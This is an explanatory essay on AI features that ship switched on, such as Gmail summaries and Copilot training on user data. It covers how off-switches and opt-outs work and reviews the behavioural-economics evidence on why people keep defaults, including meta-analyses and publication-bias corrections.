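# Default settings and the oversight of AI features that ship switched on

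## AI features that arrive switched on

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Software needs defaults because a program has to start in some state, and most of them, such as a phone's first ringtone, matter little. Some defaults now determine whether an artificial intelligence (AI) feature runs, and on whose data, before the person concerned has chosen anything. A feature that runs without that choice is default-on. Since early 2024, software companies have added AI to many products that people already used for email, documents, programming and private messages, and some of these features were running before users heard of them.

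An online shop that offers a newsletter at the checkout shows how the designs differ. Under opt-in, the box starts empty and the customer has to tick it to subscribe. Under opt-out, the shop has already ticked it and the customer has to clear it. Under active choice there is no default: the customer must answer yes or no before paying. If 20 customers in 100 subscribe under opt-in and 60 in 100 under opt-out, the default effect is 40 percentage points. The opt-out rate, meaning the share of people covered by a default who switch it off, is 40%. (The figures are invented.)

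Oversight of a default-on feature is the ability of users, organisations and regulators to know what the feature does, object to it and have it changed. Users can find it hard to know which features they have. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opens its advice on AI tools by telling readers to figure out whether they already use any. Workplace administrators oversee software on behalf of other people, but their powers are limited. Google lets them set a default for how its office products use staff data, but each employee can override it. Regulators have to notice changes that companies make for millions of people at once, such as quietly rewriting terms of service to permit AI training on user data. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has raised concerns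 about that practice.

### What exactly is on

"The AI is on by default" can describe four different situations, and a person may accept one and refuse another.

In January 2026 Google began giving American Gmail users free summaries of long email threads, written by its AI model Gemini. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) reported in June that the summaries had reached free accounts worldwide. On November 10 Google (2026) started extending them, along with a drafting tool called "Help me write", to all adults with work or school accounts, and stated that both would be "ON by default". The summaries appear above threads automatically, whereas "Help me write" runs only when prompted. In *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, Ellis (2026) describes planning to ignore Gemini and then finding this impossible.

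The summaries depend on a less visible group of settings that Google calls smart features. One lets Gmail, Chat and Meet use a person's content in those apps, another lets Google's office products share it among themselves, and a third passes it to products such as Maps and Wallet. Google leaves all three off by default for people in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and turns them on by default elsewhere. The November features reach only people whose Gmail smart features are on, so an adult in Ohio receives summaries automatically, while one in Germany must first turn on Gmail's smart features.

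Summarising a user's email is a different use from training a model on it. Google says that Gemini does not learn directly from a user's inbox, according to Hively's *Gemini could be poking through your emails* (2026). GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, does train on user data by default. From April 24, 2026, it uses what individual customers type into its coding assistant, Copilot, and what they get back, to train models unless they opt out. This data includes code snippets, file names and navigation patterns. GitHub does not train on private code in storage, but it may train on fragments of that code which Copilot handles while a programmer works. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts business and enterprise plans and allows the list of covered products to grow. Consumer ChatGPT also trains on chats unless users opt out, with business customers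 exempt, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on a small critical blog that relies on OpenAI's documentation for this point.

The exemptions depend on the contract rather than the price, since GitHub's paid individual plans are not exempt. The exemptions also create work for employers, whose staff may use personal accounts for their jobs. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves only university-managed licences. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan on institutional code must turn training off and get written approval beforehand. The university's protection then depends partly on a setting in the employee's own account.

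An AI summary setting can affect people other than the user who controls it. A Gmail summary condenses every reply in the thread, including those from people who have never used Gemini. Facebook's AI summaries of comments raise the same problem. Consumer Reports explains how to turn them off, but the setting belongs to the person who wrote the post, not to the commenters whose words Meta's AI condenses.

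### How off-switches differ

Companies often answer complaints about default-on features by pointing to the off-switch, but how much that helps depends on what the switch controls. Mozilla's Firefox browser has a single control that can turn off some or all of its AI features. Gmail has no switch for Gemini alone. Ellis found that turning off Gmail's smart features also removes the sorting of mail into Primary, Social and Promotions tabs, which is much older than Gemini, as well as suggested text and replies and the cards that show travel and parcel details. Hawkins (2026) objects in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion* that anyone who wants Gemini in Docs and Sheets must also accept it in Gmail. Chrome and Google Photos have separate AI settings, as Kenney (2026) notes in *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account*.

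Bundling AI features with other features inconveniences users and makes opt-out rates harder to interpret. If few people turn off Gmail's smart features, some of those who leave them on may like the summaries, while others may dislike them but want to keep their inbox tabs. The opt-out rate does not distinguish the two groups.

An opt-out may also fail to last. GitHub kept people out of training if they had already opted out of data collection for product improvement. Whether opt-outs last in ChatGPT is more disputed. The AI Downside describes a September 2026 discussion thread in which users reported that the training setting had turned back on after app updates or plan changes, while several users in the European Union said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The thread is not enough evidence to determine how often this happens, or whether the cause is a fault, a second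 account or a misremembered setting.

An administrator's earlier decisions may not cover new AI features, which can then be switched on before the administrator has considered them. Convective, a consultancy, warned clients in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* that from October 22, 2026, GitHub turns on Copilot features that business customers have left unconfigured. In November, KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* reported that when GitHub retires an AI model, it turns on the replacement unless an administrator has turned that default off.

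Some AI features can be only partly turned off. Consumer Reports found no way to disable Meta's AI altogether. In Gmail, the Gemini icon remains after a user turns the features off, and using it returns an error. GitHub stops collecting data for training when a person opts out, and Google warns that what it has learned while improving smart features may persist after a user turns them off or deletes the content. Someone who discovers a training setting after six months can therefore protect only the data from then on. Summaries are easier to undo because they stop appearing once turned off.

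### Designs that impose AI use

The most systematic study of these practices is *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025). Over four months from September 2024, the three design researchers collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI-related changes in 53 programs and apps. The examples came from their own devices, from friends and colleagues, and from open calls on Mastodon. They kept only features that the company presented as AI, in products that had existed without generative AI. They grouped the examples by strategy and compared the groups with an existing classification of deceptive design patterns, which are interface tricks that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make.

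One of the matches was "bad defaults", settings that start out against the user's interest. Strava, an app for recording exercise, added AI comments to people's activities with no way to turn them off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and the researchers found a way to turn this off for each video but not for all videos at once. Where an app did let people decline, the option was often worded as temporary, such as "maybe later". Vargas (2026) makes the same complaint two years later in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, writing that apps keep offering AI to people who have dismissed it.

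The study's most useful observation for oversight is that companies displayed AI features prominently, while the settings that control training on personal data were hard to find. Companies gave the features the best positions on the screen, bright gradients and several buttons each. On the social network X, turning off the use of personal data for training took five steps. A person can therefore be well aware of an AI button without knowing what happens to their data.

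Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that their collection reflects the mostly American software they use themselves, and they give no percentages for that reason. Because they were looking for pushy designs, the study establishes that these designs exist in major products but not how common they are. The researchers also write as critics of AI's environmental impact. They concede that the word "deceptive" fits imperfectly, because users generally know they are using an AI feature, but they object that users have so little power to refuse it.

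### The arguments for and against opt-in

One argument for shipping AI features switched on is that most people want to do little setup. In Lichtenberg's *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (2026), Blake Barnes, who heads Gmail's product management, describes enthusiasts, cautious learners and everyday users who want AI to solve a specific problem without complicated configuration. On that description, an opt-in summary would rarely reach everyday users, because they would never look for it. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* argues that summaries are useful because email volume is at a record high and a summary spares the reader from digging through dozens of replies.

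GitHub's argument for training by default is different because the benefit is collective. After it began using data from Microsoft employees, GitHub saw programmers accept more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, and it expects data from a wider public to help further. It also promises people who opt out the same features as everyone else, which is generous but leaves individuals with almost no private reason to opt in, so a purely voluntary scheme might collect very little data. The evidence is weaker than the argument, because GitHub gives no figures for the gain and accepting more suggestions does not necessarily produce better code.

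Companies also appeal to consistency. GitHub (2026) gave a "strong, consistent Copilot experience" as its reason for several changes, including putting its coding agent and chat tools under a single policy. Staff then find the same tools wherever they work, but administrators lose some ability to allow one tool and block another.

Critics ask for different protections. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI assistants generally be off by default in end-to-end encrypted messaging, where only the sender and recipients can read a message, because an assistant that sends messages to a company's servers can break the promise that led people to choose the service. They add that one person's consent is not enough in a group conversation and that consent needs to be managed over time. EFF likewise wants opt-in consent before AI built into a device can read encrypted conversations. On training, however,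 EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) asks only that people always be able to opt out.

A right to opt out does little for people who cannot find the form. *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, relays press coverage of an EPIC study, which found that Google, Meta and OpenAI do not clearly link to their data-sharing opt-outs from their homepages or privacy policies. By July 2026 the argument over opt-outs had reached general audiences through cases such as Meta's image tool for Instagram, since paused, which Here & Now's *Opt in or opt out* (2026) used as its example.

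Mozilla's chief executive takes a middle position. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) argues that trust starts with control and that the ability to turn AI off may be its most important feature, even though only about 1% of Firefox users turned it off completely. Google's defaults vary by feature. Barnes calls the connection of personal data to the separate Gemini app "totally opt-in", while Gmail's summaries are on by default. The companies and their critics agree that some uses of data require asking users first, but they disagree about which uses and about what to infer when people never change the setting.

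### Four quantities

Understanding what it means when people don't turn a feature off requires four separate measurements. The first is the share of people who leave it on, which is 100% minus the opt-out rate. The second is the share who know it is on. The third is the share who agree to it, meaning they understand what it does and would choose it if asked. The fourth is exposure, the number of people whose data or activity the feature processes, whether or not they use it on purpose.

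The share of people who leave a feature on, the share who agree to it, and the number exposed to it can differ widely. If 30 of a firm's 1,000 employees turn off email summaries, 97% leave them on. A survey might find that 600 employees know about the summaries and that 350 of those want them, which puts agreement at 35%. Exposure could exceed 1,000 people, because the summaries also process messages from clients and suppliers.

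Company announcements seldom include any of the four. Google says Gmail has 3 billion users, but fewer receive summaries, which go only to adults with smart features on, appear on long threads and, as of June, worked in a limited set of languages. But the 3 billion also leaves out everyone who writes to a Gmail address from another email service.

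## Theories of why people keep the setting they are given

Someone who leaves Gmail's summaries on may like them, not know about them, or have been meaning to turn them off. Economists and psychologists have proposed five main causes of default effects: effort, postponement, inattention, implied endorsement, and a sense of already owning the preset option. Depending on the cause, people's behaviour would change with, for example, an easier switch, a reminder, or less trust in whoever chose the default.

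Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, find that a planner who sees a default effect cannot work out the best policy without knowing whether people stay because of a real preference or by mistake. If switching is a real burden, a good default spares as many people as possible from having to switch. If people stay by mistake, it is better to push them to make an active choice.

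### Effort

Switching takes physical effort, such as finding a menu or filling in a form, and mental effort to decide what one wants. If physical effort is the cause, making it easier to switch should shrink the default effect. A reminder should do little, because the work remains, and distrust of whoever chose the default should matter only when it makes switching seem worth the effort.

The physical effort of changing a setting explains less than one might expect. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, by Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, studied an electricity pricing plan that households could leave by phone or online. Far more households ended up on the plan when it was the default. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, by Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), randomly assigned 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator to save either nothing or 5% of their salary by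 default. Employees could change the rate by contacting human resources in person, by phone, by email or by text. The default still had a large effect, although 87% of employees said they fully understood how the account worked.

There is better evidence that people keep defaults to avoid the mental effort of choosing. Blumenstock and colleagues tried several ways of getting employees to change their assigned contribution rate, and only a thorough financial consultation worked. The part of the consultation most closely associated with switching helped employees calculate how much they would save at different rates. In American pension plans, an intervention called Quick Enrollment replaced a long list of decisions with a card that offered one ready-made contribution rate and investment mix. It raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points, but the card was also more convenient to fill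 in, so the gain cannot be credited to reduced mental effort alone. Even with a one-click off-switch for AI summaries, undecided users still have to work out whether the summaries are useful, which takes more effort than the click.

### Postponement

People may also intend to switch but keep putting it off. The standard account is a 1999 model by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. It rests on present bias, the tendency to weigh today's burdens and benefits more heavily than later ones.

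Suppose that finding and using an off-switch takes c minutes, and that the unwanted feature wastes b minutes a day. A present-biased person multiplies every cost that falls after today by a factor β, which is below 1. Switching today costs c. Switching tomorrow costs b, because the feature wastes today's minutes too, plus βc for the effort, which now lies in the future. The person postpones when b + βc is less than c, or equivalently when

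b < (1 − β)c.

Suppose switching off a feature takes c = 10 minutes, leaving it on wastes b = 2 minutes a day, and the person gives future losses β = 0.7 times the weight of present ones. Switching it off today feels like losing 10 minutes, while waiting until tomorrow feels like losing 2 + 7 = 9 minutes, so the person waits. The comparison is the same every day, so the person never switches the feature off, even though doing so would recover the 10 minutes in five days. After a year, the feature has wasted just over 12 hours.

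Each day, the person wrongly believes they will change the setting tomorrow. Someone who foresaw the delay would compare acting now with a longer wait. Waiting two days adds up to 10.4 minutes (2 for today, 1.4 for tomorrow and 7 for the switch), which is worse than acting now, so they would wait one day at most.

In this model, making a setting easier to change works only if the effort falls far enough. Cutting the effort from 10 minutes to 8 changes nothing, because the threshold, (1 − β)c, falls only from 3 minutes a day to 2.4, which is still above the daily burden of leaving the feature on. Cutting it to 6 lowers the threshold to 1.8, and the person acts at once. A bare reminder fails because the person has not forgotten. A real deadline works because the person can no longer wait until tomorrow. Distrust helps if it makes the feature feel more burdensome, but here it would have to raise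 the daily burden above 3 minutes.

Several findings fit the theory that people keep defaults because they put off changing them. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2001 survey at a large American employer, in which 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Blumenstock and colleagues measured present bias, partly through a real task that employees could put off, and found that more present-biased employees were more likely to stay at their assigned rate. *Procrastination, Present-Biased Preferences, and Financial Behaviors* (Brown and Previtero, 2014) counted employees as procrastinators if they chose a health plan on the last possible day. Those employees also took longer to join pension plans and more often kept the default portfolio.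 These last two results are correlations, and people who leave things late may simply be busy or uninterested.

The example also unrealistically assumes that the effort is the same every day. On a quiet afternoon, ten minutes may feel like three, and the person may finally act. People who postpone will therefore often change the setting after a long delay rather than never.

### When active choice beats a default

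*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models a worker who starts at a default pension savings rate but would prefer another. The effort of switching varies randomly from period to period. In each period, the worker either makes the effort and moves permanently to the preferred rate, or stays and bears a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the two rates. The worker switches only when the effort required falls below a cutoff, which is higher for workers with more to lose by staying.

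Some waiting is sensible, since a more convenient moment may come. Present bias lowers the amount of effort people will accept to switch, so they wait too long. The workers who fare worst are often those a moderate distance from their preferred rate, because they lose enough for it to matter but not enough to make them act. Workers close to their preferred rate lose little, and those far away switch immediately.

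Carroll and colleagues then ask which policy leaves workers best off overall. If workers want similar things and procrastinate little, a default in the middle of their preferences works best. If they want different things and procrastinate a lot, active choice is better, because it ends the delay without steering everyone to one answer. If their preferences vary widely but they procrastinate only mildly, the best default may be near one end of the range, so that people at the other end are uncomfortable enough to act quickly. A good default can therefore produce many opt-outs. This contradicts the rule of thumb that a good default minimizes opt-outs, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler.

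The workers in the published model foresee their own delay. In an earlier version, Carroll and colleagues reported that the case for active choice is stronger when people do not foresee it, as with the person who never gets round to the ten-minute switch. But active choice requires effort from everyone, including people whom the default would have suited, and some must decide about things they do not understand. Carroll and colleagues therefore prefer defaults for choosing investments, but active choice for deciding how much to save.

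The planner also wants workers to do well. A company that benefits when people use its AI feature, or from the data the feature collects, has a different aim, and a feature that is mildly unwelcome to many people may still serve that aim.

### Inattention

Some people do not know that a setting exists, and others knew once but never think of it. If inattention is the cause, reminders should work well, but making the setting easier to change should do nothing for people who never look for it. Distrust should matter only if it prompts people to check their settings.

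The little evidence on reminders is discouraging. Carroll and colleagues analysed a survey posted to 1,503 employees who had not joined their pension plan. It asked how much they were saving, how much they should be saving and when they planned to enrol. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered enrolled, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer. Only 123 people answered, so 3.3% is about four people, and the comparison could easily have missed a useful effect. In Afghanistan, neither text messages nor extra financial surveys led to much switching. The clearest sign of inattention came on the first payday, when 22 of 943 participants changed their contribution.

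Both groups had been told about the plan, and a reminder about a setting is different from a first notice. These results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company told users for the first time that it trains AI on their conversations.

### Implied endorsement

Under the theory of implied endorsement, people keep a default because they believe whoever set it is recommending it. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein developed the idea in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006). Making the setting easier to change should matter little to someone who takes the default as advice. A reminder could strengthen the default effect if people read it as a second recommendation. Distrust of whoever set the default should weaken the effect and could reverse it. A clear statement that the default is not advice should also weaken it.

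People seem to treat defaults as advice mainly when they feel unsure. Carroll and colleagues describe a company that began automatically enrolling some employees in a pension plan. Employees the change did not cover moved their own investments towards the default fund. They did not copy the default contribution rate, probably because people know better how much they can afford to save than which fund to buy.

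A default can affect people's choices even when they don't see it as a recommendation. Blumenstock and colleagues assigned default savings rates by open lottery, so employees had no reason to take them as advice, but the effect was still large. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose the 5% rate that others received by default, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%.

When a default works as an endorsement, its effect depends partly on whether people trust whoever set it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice. A post on Decision Science News, a blog about decision research, notes that consumers may see a default as a recommendation in some cases and as attempted manipulation in others.

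### The preset option as something already owned

People tend to value an object more once they own it. A default may have the same effect before anyone has chosen anything, because the preset option becomes the reference point and giving it up feels like a loss. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) proposes that people consider the options one after another, starting with reasons to keep what they have, and that the reasons that come first make later ones harder to recall.

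In one study, people imagined a home renovation in which the contractor had already fitted 18 light bulbs. The bulbs were either cheap incandescent ones or efficient but more expensive fluorescent ones, and the contractor offered to swap them with no labour charge. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20% when fluorescent ones were. Participants also wrote down their thoughts, which tended to begin with the advantages of the installed bulb. In a third experiment, participants had to list the arguments for one particular bulb first. The default effect was 39 percentage points when they began with the installed bulb, but only 7 points, which was not statistically significant, when they began with the alternative.

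If people keep a setting because the arguments for it come to mind first, making it easier to change should not lead more of them to change it, and neither should a reminder that only mentions the setting. Distrust should have little effect unless it changes which arguments come to mind first. Asking people what they would gain without the feature, before asking whether they want to keep it, should lead more of them to switch it off.

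The choices in the bulb experiments were imaginary, so nobody had to make any real effort, which may be why effort predicted so little. The third experiment also had only 126 people, split into four groups. A referee for Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans before researchers collect data, noted that nobody had replicated the work. In *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, published in June 2023, Chambers recommended a plan for replicating it. Imaginary choices do not always produce default effects. For example, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) found none when they repeated an older experiment on consenting to receive health information.

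Jachimowicz and colleagues compared the causes across 58 sets of results. Two trained coders judged how likely each study's design was to trigger endorsement, a sense of ownership, or ease of staying put. Designs that scored higher on endorsement or ownership had larger default effects, while ease made no detectable difference. The coders were guessing at what participants had felt, and the ownership result weakened under a stricter statistical method. Jachimowicz and colleagues also warn that few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. That difficulty can vary a lot in practice. People in Chile could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, but later needed a notarised statement.

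### A simple product for the opt-out rate

These causes act at different points between a company turning a feature on and a person turning it off. The person has to notice the feature, want it off, and then find and use the switch. The opt-out rate is therefore roughly a product:

opt-out rate = share who notice × share of those who want it off × share of those who find and use the switch.

Inattention lowers the share of users who notice the setting. Implied endorsement and a sense of ownership lower the share who want the feature off. The mental effort of deciding does too, because people who are undecided do not want it off yet. Physical effort and postponement lower the share who use the switch. The invented figures below show three features with the same opt-out rate.

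| Feature | Notice it | Of those, want it off | Of those, use the switch | Opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 10% | 50% | 60% | 3% |
| Welcome | 80% | 5% | 75% | 3% |
| Hard to turn off | 80% | 50% | 7.5% | 3% |

In all three cases, 97% of people leave the feature on. The share of all users who know about the feature, want it off and still have it is 1% for the welcome feature, 37% for the one that is hard to turn off, and 2% for the unseen one. But 90% of the unseen feature's users have had no chance to form a view of it.

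Two changes would distinguish the cases. If the company told every user about the feature and the other shares stayed the same, the opt-out rate would rise to 30% for the unseen feature but only to 3.75% for the other two. If the company instead made the switch so easy that 75% of those who wanted the feature off used it, the rate would rise to 30% for the feature that is hard to turn off and barely change for the others.

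Real results would not match the product exactly, because the shares affect one another. People who discover a feature unprompted may care more about it than people who have to be told, so a notice would probably raise the rate by less than the product implies. Bundling features, as Gmail does, lowers the middle share because some people who dislike one feature want to keep the rest. The product also leaves out people who turn off a bundle for another reason and lose an AI feature they never noticed.

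### Which causes should be stronger for AI features

Applying these causes to AI features is an inference, since the studies above concern savings, electricity and light bulbs.

Inattention should be stronger where the processing is out of sight. A pension contribution appears on a payslip, but training on a person's chats changes nothing on the screen. Postponement should be stronger too, because the person feels no daily burden. Suppose a switch takes 3 minutes and β is again 0.7, so that a person acts only if the feature's daily burden is equivalent to losing more than 0.9 minutes. If a summary box wastes 2 minutes a day, the person turns it off today. Unease about training that is equivalent to losing half a minute a day is too small to make the person act, although opting out would make up for the 3 minutes in six days. GitHub's start date for training on user data was not a deadline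 in this model, because users could still opt out afterwards.

Many people have no settled view of AI features, which should make them more likely to treat the default as a recommendation and make deciding take more mental effort. Employees copied the default fund, a choice they were unsure about, but not the default savings rate. Few people can say how it would harm them if a model learned from their messages, so they may rely on the company's apparent judgement. People can also form their views while using the default. When the Afghan trial ended after six months, every employee had to choose whether to keep saving without matching payments. Participation was 25 percent higher among those who had started with contributions switched on. A similar effect could lead someone who would have refused AI summaries in January to want them by July.

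Moving or renaming a setting makes it harder to find, and people who have already opted out may have to do so again. Both add to the physical effort of switching, which the experiments may understate because they mostly kept switching simple.

Other causes of keeping the default should be weaker for AI features. People do not need a reminder that a feature is on if it interrupts them, and each interruption gives them a new reason to turn it off. Distrust should weaken implied endorsement, since someone who thinks a company turned on AI for its own benefit will not take the setting as advice. But distrust could lower the opt-out rate if people doubt that the switch does anything and do not bother to use it.

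## Randomised experiments on defaults

A randomised experiment assigns people to a default at random, so the groups start out alike on average. If many more people end up with an option under one default than under another, the default is the likely cause. The best-known example is an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University published in 2003. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. One group learned that residents were not donors unless they signed up, another that residents were donors unless they declined, and a third had to choose with no default. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), 42% agreed to be donors under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% under active choice.

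Participants could change the preset answer with one mouse click, so physical effort can hardly explain a default effect of 40 percentage points. But the choice was hypothetical, and each group had only about 54 people, so the margin of error on that effect is roughly 17 points either way.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), including Johnson, put the original wording to 600 people from an American online panel. They found that 61% agreed under opt-out and 59% agreed overall, which implies about 57% under opt-in. The difference between opt-out and opt-in was not statistically significant. In 2003 the odds of agreeing (the number who agree for each person who refuses) were about six times as high under opt-out as under opt-in. In the rerun they were about 1.2 times as high, with a margin of error that reaches only about 1.6, so chance is unlikely to explain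 the difference between the two experiments.

The same 600 people did respond to a default when they chose an electricity supplier. The odds of choosing green energy were about 2.7 times as high when it was the preset option. Perhaps more people had made up their minds about organ donation by 2025. The participants were also experienced survey-takers. They had already answered more than 500 questions for the same research programme, some from classic experiments on biased judgement. The rerun cannot distinguish between these explanations.

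Peng and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test "digital twins", AI simulations of particular people built by giving a language model each person's earlier answers. Under opt-out, 88% of the twins agreed to donate their organs, compared with 61% of the people they imitated. The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation and no significant one for electricity, the reverse of the human pattern. Peng and colleagues suspect that the organ donation experiment was in the language model's training data. A company that used simulated customers to forecast how many would turn a feature off could therefore get results that repeat published findings instead of predicting what its customers would do.

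### The average of 58 results

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled every experiment they could find, up to May 2017, that compared opt-in with opt-out. The 58 sets of results covered 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The measure d expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which makes it possible to combine a study of donations in dollars with a study of yes-or-no answers. For yes-or-no answers, the usual conversion is

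d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀,

where p₁ is the share who end up with the option under opt-out and p₀ is the share who do under opt-in. The 2003 result of 82% and 42% gives a d of about 0.86. An effect of 0.68 would raise a share of 50% to 81%, but a share of 10% to only 38%. Across the 38 results with yes-or-no outcomes, the average gap was 27 percentage points.

The default effect alone is not enough to calculate the opt-out rate. A 27-point effect could mean that 5% of people would turn a feature on themselves and 32% would leave it on, an opt-out rate of 68%, or that 70% would turn it on and 97% would leave it on, an opt-out rate of 3%. Predicting how many people will keep an AI feature therefore also requires an estimate of how many would turn it on themselves.

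The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Nearly two-thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, so different habits among research teams cannot be the main reason for it.

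Defaults can backfire. White and colleagues report an experiment on vaccinating boys against human papillomavirus, in which 52% of parents accepted the vaccine when it was the default and 75% when it was not. They also cite a study in which defaults for products such as computers and holiday packages backfired among sceptical consumers.

Besides implied endorsement and ownership, Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for other features that went with larger effects. Defaults moved people more in decisions about buying a product or service, by about 0.7 on the d scale, and less in environmental decisions, although the evidence for the environmental difference was weaker. Several features made no detectable difference:

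- whether the study took place in a laboratory or the field
- whether people answered online
- whether the sample exceeded 1,000 people
- whether the choice had real financial consequences.

Even with all the features included, almost all of the variation beyond sampling error remained unexplained.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the same researchers suggest that defaults have more influence when people care little about the choice, as with search engines, and less when opinions are strong and divided, as with the environment. This is an interpretation, since they did not measure how much participants cared. If it is right, defaults should have a larger effect for an email summary that most people find mildly useful than for training on private messages, provided that people know about both.

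### Publication bias

Researchers and journals sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, which makes the average published result too high. The debate over this publication bias has mostly concerned nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Defaults are one type of nudge, along with reminders and simplified letters.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of d = 0.45, which the team later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62, close to the 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found. Mertens and colleagues also found signs that small studies with positive results were overrepresented. They calculated that the average for all nudges could be close to zero if this bias was severe, but they thought severe bias less likely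 and kept the larger figure as their main estimate.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by combining several statistical models of selective publication, giving more weight to those that predict the data best. The average for all nudges fell to 0.04. They did not report defaults separately, but grouped them under "structure" with other techniques, such as changing how much effort an option takes or which options are on offer. The average for structure fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.23, and the data favoured an effect over no effect by about three to one. They call the evidence on structure undecided, but found evidence against an average effect for nudges that give people information or help them carry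 out their intentions.

The table applies the same conversion formula to these estimates. The last three columns give the share of people expected to choose an option after the nudge, each for a different starting share under opt-in.

| Estimate | d | From 10% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 38% | 81% | 98% |
| Defaults (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.62 | 35% | 79% | 98% |
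| All structure nudges, corrected, most precise estimates (Maier and colleagues) | 0.23 | 18% | 61% | 88% |
| All structure nudges, corrected, all estimates (Maier and colleagues) | 0.12 | 14% | 56% | 85% |

The lower two rows average over a category that includes weaker techniques, which may pull the average down, so they are not corrected estimates for defaults alone. For an option that half of people would choose anyway, a default might add 31 points or something much nearer 6, depending on the correction.

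Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also reduced the average effect of all nudges to nearly zero, using three other corrections. They still named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, citing the 2019 analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Goldstein, who helped run the 2003 experiment, co-signed this reply.

One of those three corrections, called trim and fill, estimates which studies are missing by looking for gaps in the pattern of results. It cut the average for all nudges to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing studies appeared to have larger effects. This is some evidence that publication bias has distorted research on defaults less than research on nudges as a whole. But Jachimowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such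 tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

There are also objections to the corrections. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 91% of the estimates are positive. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about half of all true effects must be negative, so the models imply that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones, the published record would look much the same. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the positive effects average 0.26.

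The blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different studies. Maier and colleagues, in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, called the variation between the studies an important issue. Their original article had already noted that some nudges might work even if the average effect was zero. The same caution applies to defaults, where the average combines very large effects with reversals.

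### Government trials

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoids publication bias by collecting every trial run by two teams that test nudges for American public agencies. The 126 trials that met its criteria involved more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals.

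The journal trials were much smaller, with a typical group of 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A small trial can reach statistical significance only if the measured effect is large. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten academic trials with no significant result. In the 2022 journal version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

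These figures are almost no evidence about defaults, and it would be a mistake to quote 1.4 points as the real-world effect of one, because DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis to keep the nudges comparable. The government teams had run only one such trial, with two versions of the nudge. Institutional constraints largely ruled out changing defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos expect would have had larger effects than the letters and emails the teams mostly tested. In *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) report that adding the default trials back does not meaningfully change the main result, but the government sample has too few of them to change it much.

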